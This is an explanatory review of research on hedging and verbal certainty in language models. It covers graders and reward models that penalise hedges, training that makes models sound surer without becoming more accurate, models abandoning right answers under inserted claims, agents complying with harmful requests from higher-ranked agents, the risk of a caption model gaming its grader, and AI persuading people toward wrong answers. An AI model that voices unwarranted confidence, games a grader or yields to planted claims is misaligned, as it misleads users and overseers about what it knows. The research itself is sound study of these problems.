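| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.3% |
| Four models fine-tuned for grading | 26.3–68.4% |

The models trained specifically for grading did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones. Attractive formatting changed 22.1% of Claude's correct choices, nearly four times as many as assertive wording did.

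These percentages could be too high, because some choices would probably have changed after any rewriting and there was no neutral rewrite for comparison. They could also be too low, because Hongli Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs for which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still preferred the better response after the rewrite. This was meant to remove pairs whose quality had changed, but it also removed pairs in which the assertive wording had led Gemini to prefer the worse response. The rewrites changed both responses at once, so the results don't separate the effect of hedges from that of boosters. Much stronger models are now available as graders and may be less susceptible.

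Graders also penalise hedges where there is no single right answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), every model tested scored confident job interview answers higher than hedged ones, with averages of 3.28 and 2.61. Three methods of reducing the bias helped overall, but some models kept it or became more biased. An employer might legitimately value confidence in some jobs, so this is less clearly an error than rejecting a right answer to a factual question.

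### Reward models

A reward model is a grader that gives each answer a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person has chosen one and rejected the other. The training adjusts its scores, R, to fit this formula:

P(person chooses answer A over answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Equal scores imply a 50% chance, and a lead of one point implies about 73%.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Lee and colleagues found the same order in most of their graders. However, the responses stopped before giving an answer, and a reward model may score such fragments unreliably.

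*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking, on complete answers worded with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it. Hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

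Hongli Zhou and colleagues also tested one of these models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and only 6.3% of its correct choices changed in their test. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Fein's average includes weaker models and because a hedge makes up much more of a one-sentence answer than of a long response that differs from the alternative in many other ways.

Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, took the difference, and subtracted that component whenever the model scored a new answer. Afterwards, each reward model behaved roughly as a good grader should, favouring plain wording on questions where it had originally ranked the right answer first and hedged wording on the others.

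Reward models also respond to stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two copies of the same answer and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to one and "Confidence: 2" to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher number, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer.

### Do people dislike hedges too?

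Lee and colleagues found almost no bias in people. Nine people graded 100 of the factual answers, with three people assigned to each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and boosted answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, a difference of one judgement out of 300.

With a group this small, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 5 points, so the study could have missed a modest bias. On the same mix of answers, a grader with GPT-4o's bias would lose about 10 points of accuracy, and a grader with GPT-4-turbo's bias would lose about 2. People were therefore less biased than GPT-4o, but not clearly less biased than GPT-4-turbo.

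Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reached a different conclusion after examining the data used to train the OpenAssistant reward model. The human raters were slightly less likely to choose texts with hedges, and they showed no preference for boosters. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, while boosters appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%, respectively.

These figures imply that raters rejected the hedged text about 53% of the time. In the formula above, a score gap of 0.12 would produce that rate. The OpenAssistant model's gap between plain and hedged openings was 5.9, about 50 times as large. Either the reward model's preference for plain wording was much stronger than its raters', or testing it on unfinished answers made its bias look larger than it is.

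Even the raters' slight preference for unhedged answers may not be a reaction to wording, because hedged answers are often worse. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of the models' hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones. Raters judging only correctness would therefore reject hedged answers more often.

Lee's graders could see the reference answer, so they had no need to penalise a hedge as a sign that the answer might be wrong. A rater without a reference answer might sensibly treat it as a warning. In another experiment by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, people who mostly didn't know the answers relied on nearly 90% of plain responses but looked up the answer after about 90% of hedged ones.

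This difference could explain why people seem unbiased in one study and biased in the other, but the evidence from models is mixed. Lee's graders had a reference answer when they judged single answers and none when they compared two:

| Grader | Points lost by hedging GPT-4's right answer, reference shown | Points lost by hedging the right response of two, no reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.2 | 30.2 |
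| Llama-3-70B | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0 | 5.0 |

Three graders lost less with a reference answer, as the explanation predicts, but Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o lost more. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is only a rough test. A better test would give people the same plain and hedged answers and show the reference to only half of the people. The human results may not need a special explanation, since Lee's sample was too small to rule out a bias as slight as the one in the preference data.

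### How a grader's preference changes a model

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write the kinds of answer that the reward model scores highly. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to a right answer and 1 to a wrong one, and deducts 0.5 for any hedge. A model that is right 60% of the time would average:

- 2.2 points if it never hedges
- 2.0 points if it hedges only its wrong answers
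- 1.7 points if it always hedges

Even perfectly placed hedges reduce the reward, so training pushes the model to drop them all. It sounds surer without becoming any more accurate.

Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found the expected change in wording in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Models without training on human preferences produced more hedges than boosters, and models with it did the reverse. But these models also differed in other aspects of their training, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward model caused the change.

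Leng and colleagues provide better evidence, though about stated confidence rather than wording. They trained Llama-3-8B twice on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One run used an ordinary reward model, and the other used a version retrained to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The table shows the average gap between the trained model's stated confidence and its accuracy (lower is better).

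| Questions | Before training | Ordinary reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.861 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
| Science | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| Misconceptions | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.495 | 0.385 |

The ordinary reward model widened the gap on five of the six sets, and the retrained one narrowed it on all six. Accuracy differed between the two runs by no more than 3 points, so the improvement came mainly from changes in the confidence scores.

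When Leng and colleagues trained with the ordinary reward model but never asked for confidence scores, the gap shrank on four of the six sets. A biased reward model seems to do the most harm when the answers it scores include expressions of confidence.

Assertive wording may come from how answers are scored as well as from human preferences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that when a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", a guess always has the higher expected score. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), rewarding models only for correct answers made them more overconfident than the other reward schemes did. That result doesn't depend on human preferences, so removing raters' bias against hedges would not be enough to make models express doubt when they should.

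A different grader can also push a model toward hedging too much. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training a model to write image captions, with a reward based on comparing the captions' claims. The designers were concerned that the model would game the grader by hedging systematically, so they allowed each caption a number of hedges based on its length and cut the reward by about 10% for each extra one. Five extra hedges reduced a caption's reward by about 39%, whether or not the doubt was justified.

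## Is it the certainty that persuades, or something that comes with it?

Receivers can accept certain-sounding answers more often than hedged ones even if they ignore the wording, because the certain-sounding answers may be right more often. Suppose a model gives 50 answers that sound certain, 40 of them right, and 50 hedged answers, 20 of them right. If receivers judge only the content, accepting 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, they will accept 38 of the certain-sounding answers and 24 of the hedged ones.

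| | Certain wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 36 of 40 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All answers accepted | 38 of 50 (76%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

The bottom row has a gap of 28 points, even though rewording an answer would never change whether receivers accept it. The gap disappears in the first two rows, which separate right answers from wrong ones. Correctness is a confounder here, meaning it affects both how the model words an answer and whether receivers accept it.

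Separating correct answers from wrong ones controls only for correctness. If a model states its plausible wrong answers with certainty and hedges its implausible ones, receivers may accept the certain ones more often just because they are more plausible. An experimenter can avoid all such problems by assigning the wording at random, as long as the rewording changes nothing else.

Other things that affect acceptance could produce the same kind of gap. They include whether the message gives an answer at all, who the speaker is, how close the claim is to the receiver's own view, and how much information the message contains.

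### An answer without a speaker

Models often give up a right answer when the prompt shows several other agents agreeing on a wrong one. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether the other agents are necessary. They asked six open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from seven test sets. They then inserted some text and asked each question again. In the main test, the text was six lines asserting the wrong option that the model had originally rated most likely. Their measure is the harmful revision rate:

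harmful revision rate = P(second answer wrong | first answer right)

| Inserted text | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check the answer | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B" six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Named people who say "I'm fairly sure it's B" or "I think it's B" | 66.8% |
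| "The answer is B" from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the revision therefore happens even when the lines aren't attributed to a speaker. Attributing them to anonymous people made them slightly less persuasive, while attributing them to an expert panel added 13 points.

Some of these revisions may happen only because the inserted lines disrupt the model. When all six lines asserted the *right* answer without a speaker, models that had started with that answer still abandoned it 25.7% of the time. But most of the harmful revisions do seem to follow the inserted answer, whose probability rose by an average of 0.79 when the model switched answers.

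The effect was also smaller when the multiple-choice options were hidden. Two of the models then abandoned 75.4% of their right answers after the lines with no speaker. They abandoned about 49% when only asked to double-check, so the inserted answer added 26.5 percentage points, compared with 56 in the main test.

Hu and Qu used plain statements in every version that asserted an answer, except the one with named people, so certainty was constant across those versions. Plain statements already sound fairly certain, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect depends on the absence of a hedge. Replacing "The answer is B" with "The answer might be B" and leaving out the speaker would test this. "Might" ranks low in EoBench, which suggests that the hedged line would be less persuasive.

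In a rough comparison, named people who hedged were more persuasive than named people who made plain statements in a separate control. The harmful revision rate was 66.8% with hedging and 55.1% with plain statements. The hedged statements also varied in phrasing, and their introduction said that the people had discussed the question, which may have made the answer seem better considered. Those differences apparently outweighed the effect of hedges as mild as "I'm fairly sure".

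What a model is told about the text's origin also affects how often it changes its answer. In a test with two of the models, six identical assertions produced harmful revision rates of 97.0% with no description, 98.9% when described as a retrieved reference and 52.0% when described as an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an inserted answer as evidence and weight it according to its description. Repetition wasn't necessary. In a related test, a single line with no speaker changed 91.6% of right answers, more than the 74.7% changed by six identical lines.

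An experiment on boosters such as "definitely" also needs to test the same claim without the booster. If "It's definitely B" changes 70% of a model's answers and "It's B" changes 67%, the booster accounts for at most 3 percentage points.

### The speaker's group and rank

People and models may also respond to the source of a message, and trusted sources may use more certain wording than others. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, varied only the labels on the speakers. They showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers and measured how often a model dropped its own answer for the peers' answer. Without labels, models switched 13.3% of the time.

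| Labels | Peers in the model's own group | Peers in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The largest drop came from the colours, which carry no information about who is likely to be right. Models also followed peers from another family less often than unlabelled peers. The increase for peers from a model's own family was significant only when Soffer and colleagues left out a small Llama model that became less conformist under every label. Excluding a model after seeing its results weakens the evidence.

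Because of the labels, a right answer could even make models more likely to choose a wrong one. Models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of label. This rose to 21.4% when one member of the other group gave the right answer.

Certainty is constant across these results, so they show that identity has an effect of its own. That effect may be small in models that reason before answering. When Soffer and colleagues told the models to think step by step, conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%, and neither group's label made a significant difference on average.

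The effect of rank is harder to separate from that of wording. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) examines whether a difference in power can change a model's existing preference, such as by convincing it that nuclear energy is safe. Researchers had pairs of agents play roles such as manager and employee in conversations of 10 to 15 exchanges. According to Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, the lower-ranking agents were easier to persuade and complied more often with harmful requests.

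The agents wrote their own messages, so those playing managers may have hedged less or given firmer instructions. The researchers found that the agents' pronouns and how far they mirrored each other's language differed with rank. But the four patterns they looked for did not include hedging, so they did not measure verbal certainty. If managers did write with more certainty, that could be part of how rank made them persuasive rather than an alternative explanation.

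### Claims the receiver already half accepts

Models yield much more readily to an answer they might have given themselves. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested this on six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times. For "the ______ destruction of the rainforest", for example, GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless". Another model then supplied words that the first had never written, with meanings near to, moderately close to or far from its most frequent answer.

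Next, the model chose among four options: a pair of these words and two fillers. It did so 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked the word in the pair that it had chosen less often alone. The conformity shift is the difference between the two shares:

shift = share choosing the participants' word after seeing their answers − share choosing it alone

With ten participants, the average shift was 49 points toward another word the model had often written itself, 30 toward a near word, 24 toward a moderately close one and zero toward a far one. The difference between the shifts toward near and moderately close words was not statistically significant.

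Closeness to the model's favourite word can't be the whole explanation, because the shift was 43 points even when the favourite was not an option and the model had to choose between a near and a moderately close word. Models may yield mainly when they rate two options about equally. The options often are equally good in these sentences, so yielding is not necessarily a mistake.

*Beyond Correctness* finds something similar on visual grid puzzles, which do have right answers. Models were particularly likely to abandon a right answer when their peers' wrong answers were nearly right. By contrast, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025) found no sign in simulated debates that agents are influenced only by peers whose opinions are close to their own. The agents did favour some opinions over others, and logical fallacies helped to change their opinions. Closeness may therefore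 matter less when agents exchange arguments instead of bare answers.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's participants gave only single words, so certainty did not vary. In ordinary use, though, closeness and certainty probably go together, especially between copies of one model. If a fact appears often in the training data, one copy will tend to sound certain about it and the other will already be inclined to agree. The second copy would then accept confidently worded claims more often, even if it ignored the wording. This may help explain why an agent's relative confidence predicted its influence in group discussions.

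Closeness could also hide a real effect of wording. If receivers reject far-fetched claims and accept obvious ones regardless of wording, an experiment using only such claims would find that certainty makes no difference. To detect an effect, researchers should include claims that receivers accept about half the time when the claims are stated plainly.

### More information or more conviction?

A persuasive message may sound certain because it is full of facts. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for persuading others. The persuaders chatted with people taking a quiz, and the experimenters decided at random whether they would argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers picked the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1%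 when a person did. They picked the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a person did.

Claude was more persuasive than people with both right and wrong answers, so correctness can't explain its advantage, though it does explain the gap in the opening example. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's messages persuaded more because they expressed more conviction. They based this on an analysis of the messages and did not vary the conviction, so any other difference between Claude's messages and people's could also explain the advantage.

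The amount of information that comes with certainty may well be what persuades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Each model received one of eight persuasion strategies at random. The most effective strategy, supplying facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

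Across the eight strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were so few strategies. Across all the randomised conditions, which also varied the model and its training, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion.

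Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the prompts but not the number of claims the model made. A prompt that asks for facts may also lead a model to write more authoritatively. Their analysis of information does not separate the effect of that tone from the effect of the claims, so the role of certainty remains open.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examines certainty more directly. In its experiments, AI systems beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had prepared and could earn bonuses. The systems averaged 294 words per message, and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and reply speed, the number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

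Boosters did not explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer boosters and hedges than the human persuaders did, and fewer maximizers, which are words such as "completely" that push a claim to its extreme. Adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce its advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the density of maximizers statistically accounted for an LLM's advantage in the earlier quiz experiment, so the result may depend on the model or the task.

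Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%, so persuasion seems to depend on how many claims people read rather than how many are true. These figures are based on group averages, so they don't show how well the number of claims predicts an individual reader's reaction.

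This is good evidence against boosters as the source of the AI's advantage, but weaker evidence against verbal certainty in general. Text with few hedges and few boosters is mostly plain statements, and a long series of plainly stated facts can sound very sure. Counting hedges and boosters would miss this. The limit on length and speed doesn't rule out certainty either, because shorter and slower messages may also have sounded less authoritative. An experiment could separate the effect of certainty from that of the number of claims by giving people either 12 or 37 claims and independently varying whether those claims are stated plainly or with hedges.

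Length can also distort studies that count hedges. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) relates the number of hedges to how strong people found an argument in two collections of human writing. Arguments with more hedges were slightly weaker in one collection, but in the other, taken from the Reddit forum Change My View, each extra hedge was associated with 3% higher odds of success. Longer posts have room for more hedges and more reasons, so the reasons may explain the apparent effect of the hedges. Dividing the number of hedges by the number of words, as the paper also does, reduces this problem. In both collections, the number of hedges explained about 1% of the variation or less.

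### When a rewrite changes more than the certainty

Experimenters often have a language model rewrite a text to sound more or less sure, but the rewrite can easily change the content too. A model told to sound unsure may add reasons for doubt, as happened in Steyvers's experiment, and one told to sound sure may add evidence or drop an exception. Hedges also add words, so the less certain version tends to be longer unless the model cuts something else.

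Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tried to prevent this with detailed instructions. They told Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 research papers in two styles, one more confident and one less, and to keep the length, structure and scientific content the same. Six other models then reviewed the papers and consistently preferred the more confident versions.

Even careful instructions don't keep the meaning fixed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate the method with a passage from their own introduction, which describes changing a paper's style "while preserving" its content. The less confident version changed this to "while seeking to preserve", which leaves open whether the attempt succeeded. The confident version changed a statement that papers in different styles "differ" in quality to "invariably differ", which a single exception would refute.

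The researchers checked all the papers automatically. They also had Claude write two versions that varied the range of vocabulary and sentence structure instead of confidence.

| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words | Embedding similarity | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 | – | – |
| More confident | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Less confident | 13.6 | 0.7 | 0.998 | 0.895 |
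| More varied English | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.997 | 0.963 |
| Less varied English | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.998 | 0.982 |

Embedding similarity compares numerical representations of the passages, with 1 as the maximum. It can catch a rewrite that goes off topic, but it barely distinguishes these versions and would probably miss a change such as "invariably". AlignScore, which estimates whether one text is factually consistent with another, is more sensitive. Its scores were lowest for the less confident papers, but this could reflect the hedges themselves as well as changes to the facts.

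To separate these possibilities, Macharla Vasu and colleagues deleted the hedges and boosters and recalculated the score. The score rose from 0.895 to 0.935, so the certainty words account for some of the loss. The rest could come from hedging that the deletion missed or from real changes in content, and we could only tell which by reading the papers closely.

The two versions with different English serve as a control, because Claude rewrote those papers too. The reviewers' preferences between them were much weaker and varied from model to model, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the preference for confident papers.

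The reviewers may have been penalising heavy hedging more than rewarding confidence, much as grader models do with short answers. A 6,000-word paper would contain about 9 hedges in the original, 5 in the confident version and 82 in the less confident one, so most of the contrast comes from added hedges.

Length needs its own check, because models don't reliably follow instructions about it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models consistently overshot their word limit and others undershot it. They corrected this by giving each model a new target every day:

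new target = (desired average − p × average so far) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the desired average is 50 words and the first half of the conversations averaged 60, the target for the second half is 40. This equalises the overall averages, but individual messages can still differ in length. It also doesn't equalise the number of claims, which researchers would have to count separately.

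Small edits, such as Du and colleagues' templates, are easier to control. Park and colleagues also checked that their word swaps did not change the length of the explanations. By contrast, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a model to rewrite the text, with a prompt that includes a list of hedging words and an instruction to preserve the original meaning. That instruction may help, but someone still has to compare the rewrite with the original.

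## How well do word lists measure verbal certainty?

Word lists measure verbal certainty only roughly, so they are better for comparing large groups of texts than for scoring single answers. Several findings in earlier sections depend on them. Biswas and Lin used lists of hedges and boosters to predict what chatbot users would do next, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted such words to test whether boosters explained why AI systems were more persuasive than people. Both found little effect, which is hard to interpret if the lists miss much of what makes a text sound certain.

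### From a list to a score

The usual method is to count the boosters in a text, subtract the number of hedges and adjust for length. Researchers must first choose which words to count. Parfenova and colleagues, who scored how assertive models sounded in group discussions, compiled by hand 65 certainty expressions, such as "without a doubt", and 70 hedging expressions, such as "from what I gather".

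van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used a much shorter list. They had models judge disputes posted on Reddit, and wanted to know whether small changes to a post made the models' explanations more tentative. This is their full list, where an asterisk stands for any ending:

- **Boosters:** clearly, obviously, definitely, certainly, undoubtedly, unquestionably, absolutely
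- **Hedges:** seem\*, appear\*, might, could, may, perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely, unclear, uncertain

A shorter word list misses more hedges and boosters, but a larger share of its matches are real ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered adding "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" to their list of hedges, then read 200 randomly chosen uses. About two thirds asserted a judgement, as in "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest described someone's feelings as reasonable. None was a hedge, so they left the words out.

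Long lists can include many words that don't express doubt. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merged two earlier sources into a list of 536 "hedging terms". Three reviewers judged that 386 of them made a text less certain, 46 (such as "definitely") made it more certain, and 104 (such as "conclusion") did neither. A program that counted every term as a hedge would misclassify 28% of the list.

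Word lists also differ in how they are matched to a text. van Nuenen and Sachdeva match whole words, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may". *Who Flips?* matches strings of letters even inside longer words, and its hedges include "but", "though" and "may", so it finds hedges in "contribute", "thought" and "mayor". Whole-word matching can also make mistakes, since the entry "appear\*" matches "appearance". *Who Flips?* also treats "however" and "while" as hedges, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva exclude them because these words organise a text rather than weaken a claim.

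Negation can reverse a word's meaning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ignore a hedge or booster if any of the three words before it is "not", "no", "never", "neither", "nor" or a contraction such as "can't". This works for "It can't possibly be Paris", where "possibly" strengthens the denial. But the rule also ignores "definitely" in "No, it's definitely Paris", where "No" doesn't negate it. And because the rule only removes matches, "That is not clearly wrong" scores the same as a plain statement, when it should probably count as a hedge.

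Some sentences are too complex for any rule based on word lists. One example in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) begins "I'm almost certain I'm wrong, but maybe". A list that counts "certain" as a booster and "maybe" as a hedge would score this as zero, although the speaker expects to be wrong.

### Adjusting for length

Longer texts have room for more hedges and boosters, so researchers usually divide by the number of words:

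score per 100 words = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / words

"It might have opened in 1932" has six words and one hedge, which gives a score of −16.7. If the model adds 94 words of history without any hedges or boosters, the score rises to −1, although the date is just as doubtful. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva leave out texts of fewer than 20 words because their scores are unstable, but the same cutoff would exclude many of the short answers used in experiments on acceptance.

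The alternative is to divide by the number of markers found:

balance = (boosters − hedges) / (boosters + hedges)

The balance score is the number of boosters minus the number of hedges, divided by their total. It runs from −1 (only hedges) to 1 (only boosters) and doesn't change when a model adds neutral text. It can rank texts differently from a score that counts boosters minus hedges per 100 words. For example, a 100-word answer with one booster and no hedges has a balance of 1 and a per-100-word score of 1. A 100-word answer with six boosters and two hedges has a lower balance, 0.5, but a higher per-100-word score, 4.

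The balance is also undefined for a text with no markers, which is common. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (Khan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) compared 199 remarks by human project managers with 199 written by Llama 3.1 8B for the same points in the meetings. Its word list counted hedges and expressions of empathy together. The median score was zero for both humans and Llama, so at least half of the remarks in each group contained no listed term, and the list could not rank those remarks.

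Their data also show why hedge counts should be adjusted for length. The humans used 116 hedges and Llama used 94, but Llama's remarks were much longer, so the humans used about 2.5 hedges per 100 words and Llama about 1.2.

### Four sentences scored by hand

The table shows scores for four sentences, calculated as boosters minus hedges with each list. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva would normally exclude texts this short, but any of these sentences could appear in a longer answer.

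| Sentence | Long list (Parfenova and colleagues) | Short list (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1932" | 0 | 0 | Sure |
| "It is certainly possible" | +1 | +1 | Unsure whether it is true |
| "You must restart it" | +1 | 0 | A firm instruction |
| "Further research is necessary" | 0 | 0 | Unsure about the finding |

"It is certainly possible" scores as more certain than "It opened in 1932" on both lists, because "certainly" is a booster and "possible" isn't among the hedges. Each sentence has four words, so the one booster raises the first sentence's score to 25 per 100 words. Parfenova and colleagues print only examples from their lists, so their full hedge list may contain "possible", which would lower the score to zero, the same as the plain statement's.

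"You must restart it" gets a point on the long list because the list includes "must" as a certainty expression. The sentence has high directive force, but it doesn't show how sure the writer is that restarting will help.

The last sentence is shortened from an example in Pei and Jurgens (2021), *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*: "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". The original contains no hedge from their list, but it clearly expresses doubt about the cause. It also expresses confidence that more research is needed, so a single score can't fully describe its certainty. Pei and Jurgens therefore rate the certainty of different aspects of a finding separately, including its probability, any numbers in it and any action it suggests.

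### Agreement with human ratings

Pei and Jurgens also tested how closely hedge counts match readers' impressions. Trained readers used a six-point scale to rate how certain scientific findings from research abstracts and news reports sounded, and 1,551 findings received usable ratings. Findings with more hedges tended to sound less certain, with a correlation of −0.55, but hedge counts accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the ratings.

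Disagreement between readers explains a small part of the shortfall. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we treat that figure as the reliability of one reader's rating, even a perfect measure of certainty would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.8 to 0.9, which is still far above 0.55.

The correlation may be lower in ordinary text. Because most scientific sentences sound certain, Pei and Jurgens chose their first 1,000 findings so that half contained a hedge. This makes the hedge count vary more, which tends to strengthen a correlation. But they counted only hedges, and a list that also included boosters might have correlated more strongly.

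They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the ratings from how often each hedge word appeared. Its predictions on new sentences were useless, with a correlation of −0.02 with the ratings. A similar model that used all the words in a sentence, including the hedges, reached 0.55. Hedge words do carry some information, so the first result may reflect a problem with fitting a separate weight to each hedge rather than a complete failure of hedge counts.

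Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, tested a list of 540 hedges on 949 sentences that they had labelled as uncertain, neutral or certain. The list matched the labels significantly less well than two classifiers trained on human judgements of certainty. The sentences came from life-science papers, so this result concerns scientific prose, not chatbot answers.

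General-purpose lists need the same kind of test. The best known is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts words into categories such as "tentative" and "certainty". It inspired van Nuenen and Sachdeva's shorter list. LIWC's developers had judges decide which words belonged in each category and checked whether words in the same category tended to occur together. But people who write "definitely" may also write "certainly" without sounding surer to their readers. Hunter and Grant write in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective* that almost all direct evaluations of LIWC were narrow and came from its creators and supporters.

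A newer list, the Certainty Lexicon, comes from marketing research. Rocklage, He and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Beyond Sentiment* to measure how certain consumers sound. A chatbot answering a factual question may express certainty differently from a consumer describing a purchase, so the list would need a separate comparison with readers' ratings of chatbot answers.

### The cost of a weak measure

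An imperfect list makes the link between certainty and acceptance look weaker than it is. Suppose the certainty that readers perceive correlates with acceptance at 0.40, and a list correlates with perceived certainty at 0.55. If the list's errors are unrelated to acceptance, the expected correlation between its scores and acceptance is:

0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22

If perceived certainty had a correlation of 0.40 with acceptance and the list's scores had one of 0.22, perceived certainty would account for 16% of the variation in acceptance and the scores for only about 5%. A study would need about 47 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the first correlation, and about 160 to detect the second. A small study that used the list could therefore easily miss a moderate effect.

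A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it stays too low. The associations Biswas and Lin found may therefore be weak partly because of their word lists, even though their sample was large.

A researcher who knows how well the list works can correct for this by dividing 0.22 by 0.55, which gives 0.40 again. But the 0.55 comes from science writing and may not apply to other texts. The correction also fails if the list's errors are related to acceptance. For example, the list counts polite hedges as doubt, but they might make readers more willing to accept an answer. The measured correlation could then be below 0.22, or even negative.

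### Plain statements in the middle

A plain statement scores 0, halfway between a statement with one hedge (−1) and a statement with one booster (+1), but readers usually take it as certain. If people accepted 50% of hedged answers, 80% of plain ones and 80% of boosted ones, a straight line fitted to equal numbers of each would predict rates of 55%, 70% and 85%. The line would imply that adding a booster to a plain answer raises acceptance by 15 points, although the actual rate is 80% with or without it.

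Counting hedges and boosters separately avoids the problem, because it gives each its own estimated effect. It also allows for boosters making people *less* likely to rely on an answer, as Rathi and colleagues reported.

Plain statements also differ in how certain they sound. According to *Verb Tense*, a study of consumer language, the present tense suggests more confidence than the past tense because it goes beyond one person's experience at one time. "This hotel is quiet" may therefore sound surer than "This hotel was quiet", but a word list scores both as zero.

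### One word, several meanings

The modal verbs "may", "could" and "must" are common in chatbot answers, and all of them have uses unrelated to doubt:

| Word | Use that concerns certainty | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| may | "It may be the battery" | "You may leave early"; "The shop opened in May" |
| could | "It could be the battery" | "She could read at four"; "Could you restart it?" |
| must | "It must be the battery" | "You must restart it" |

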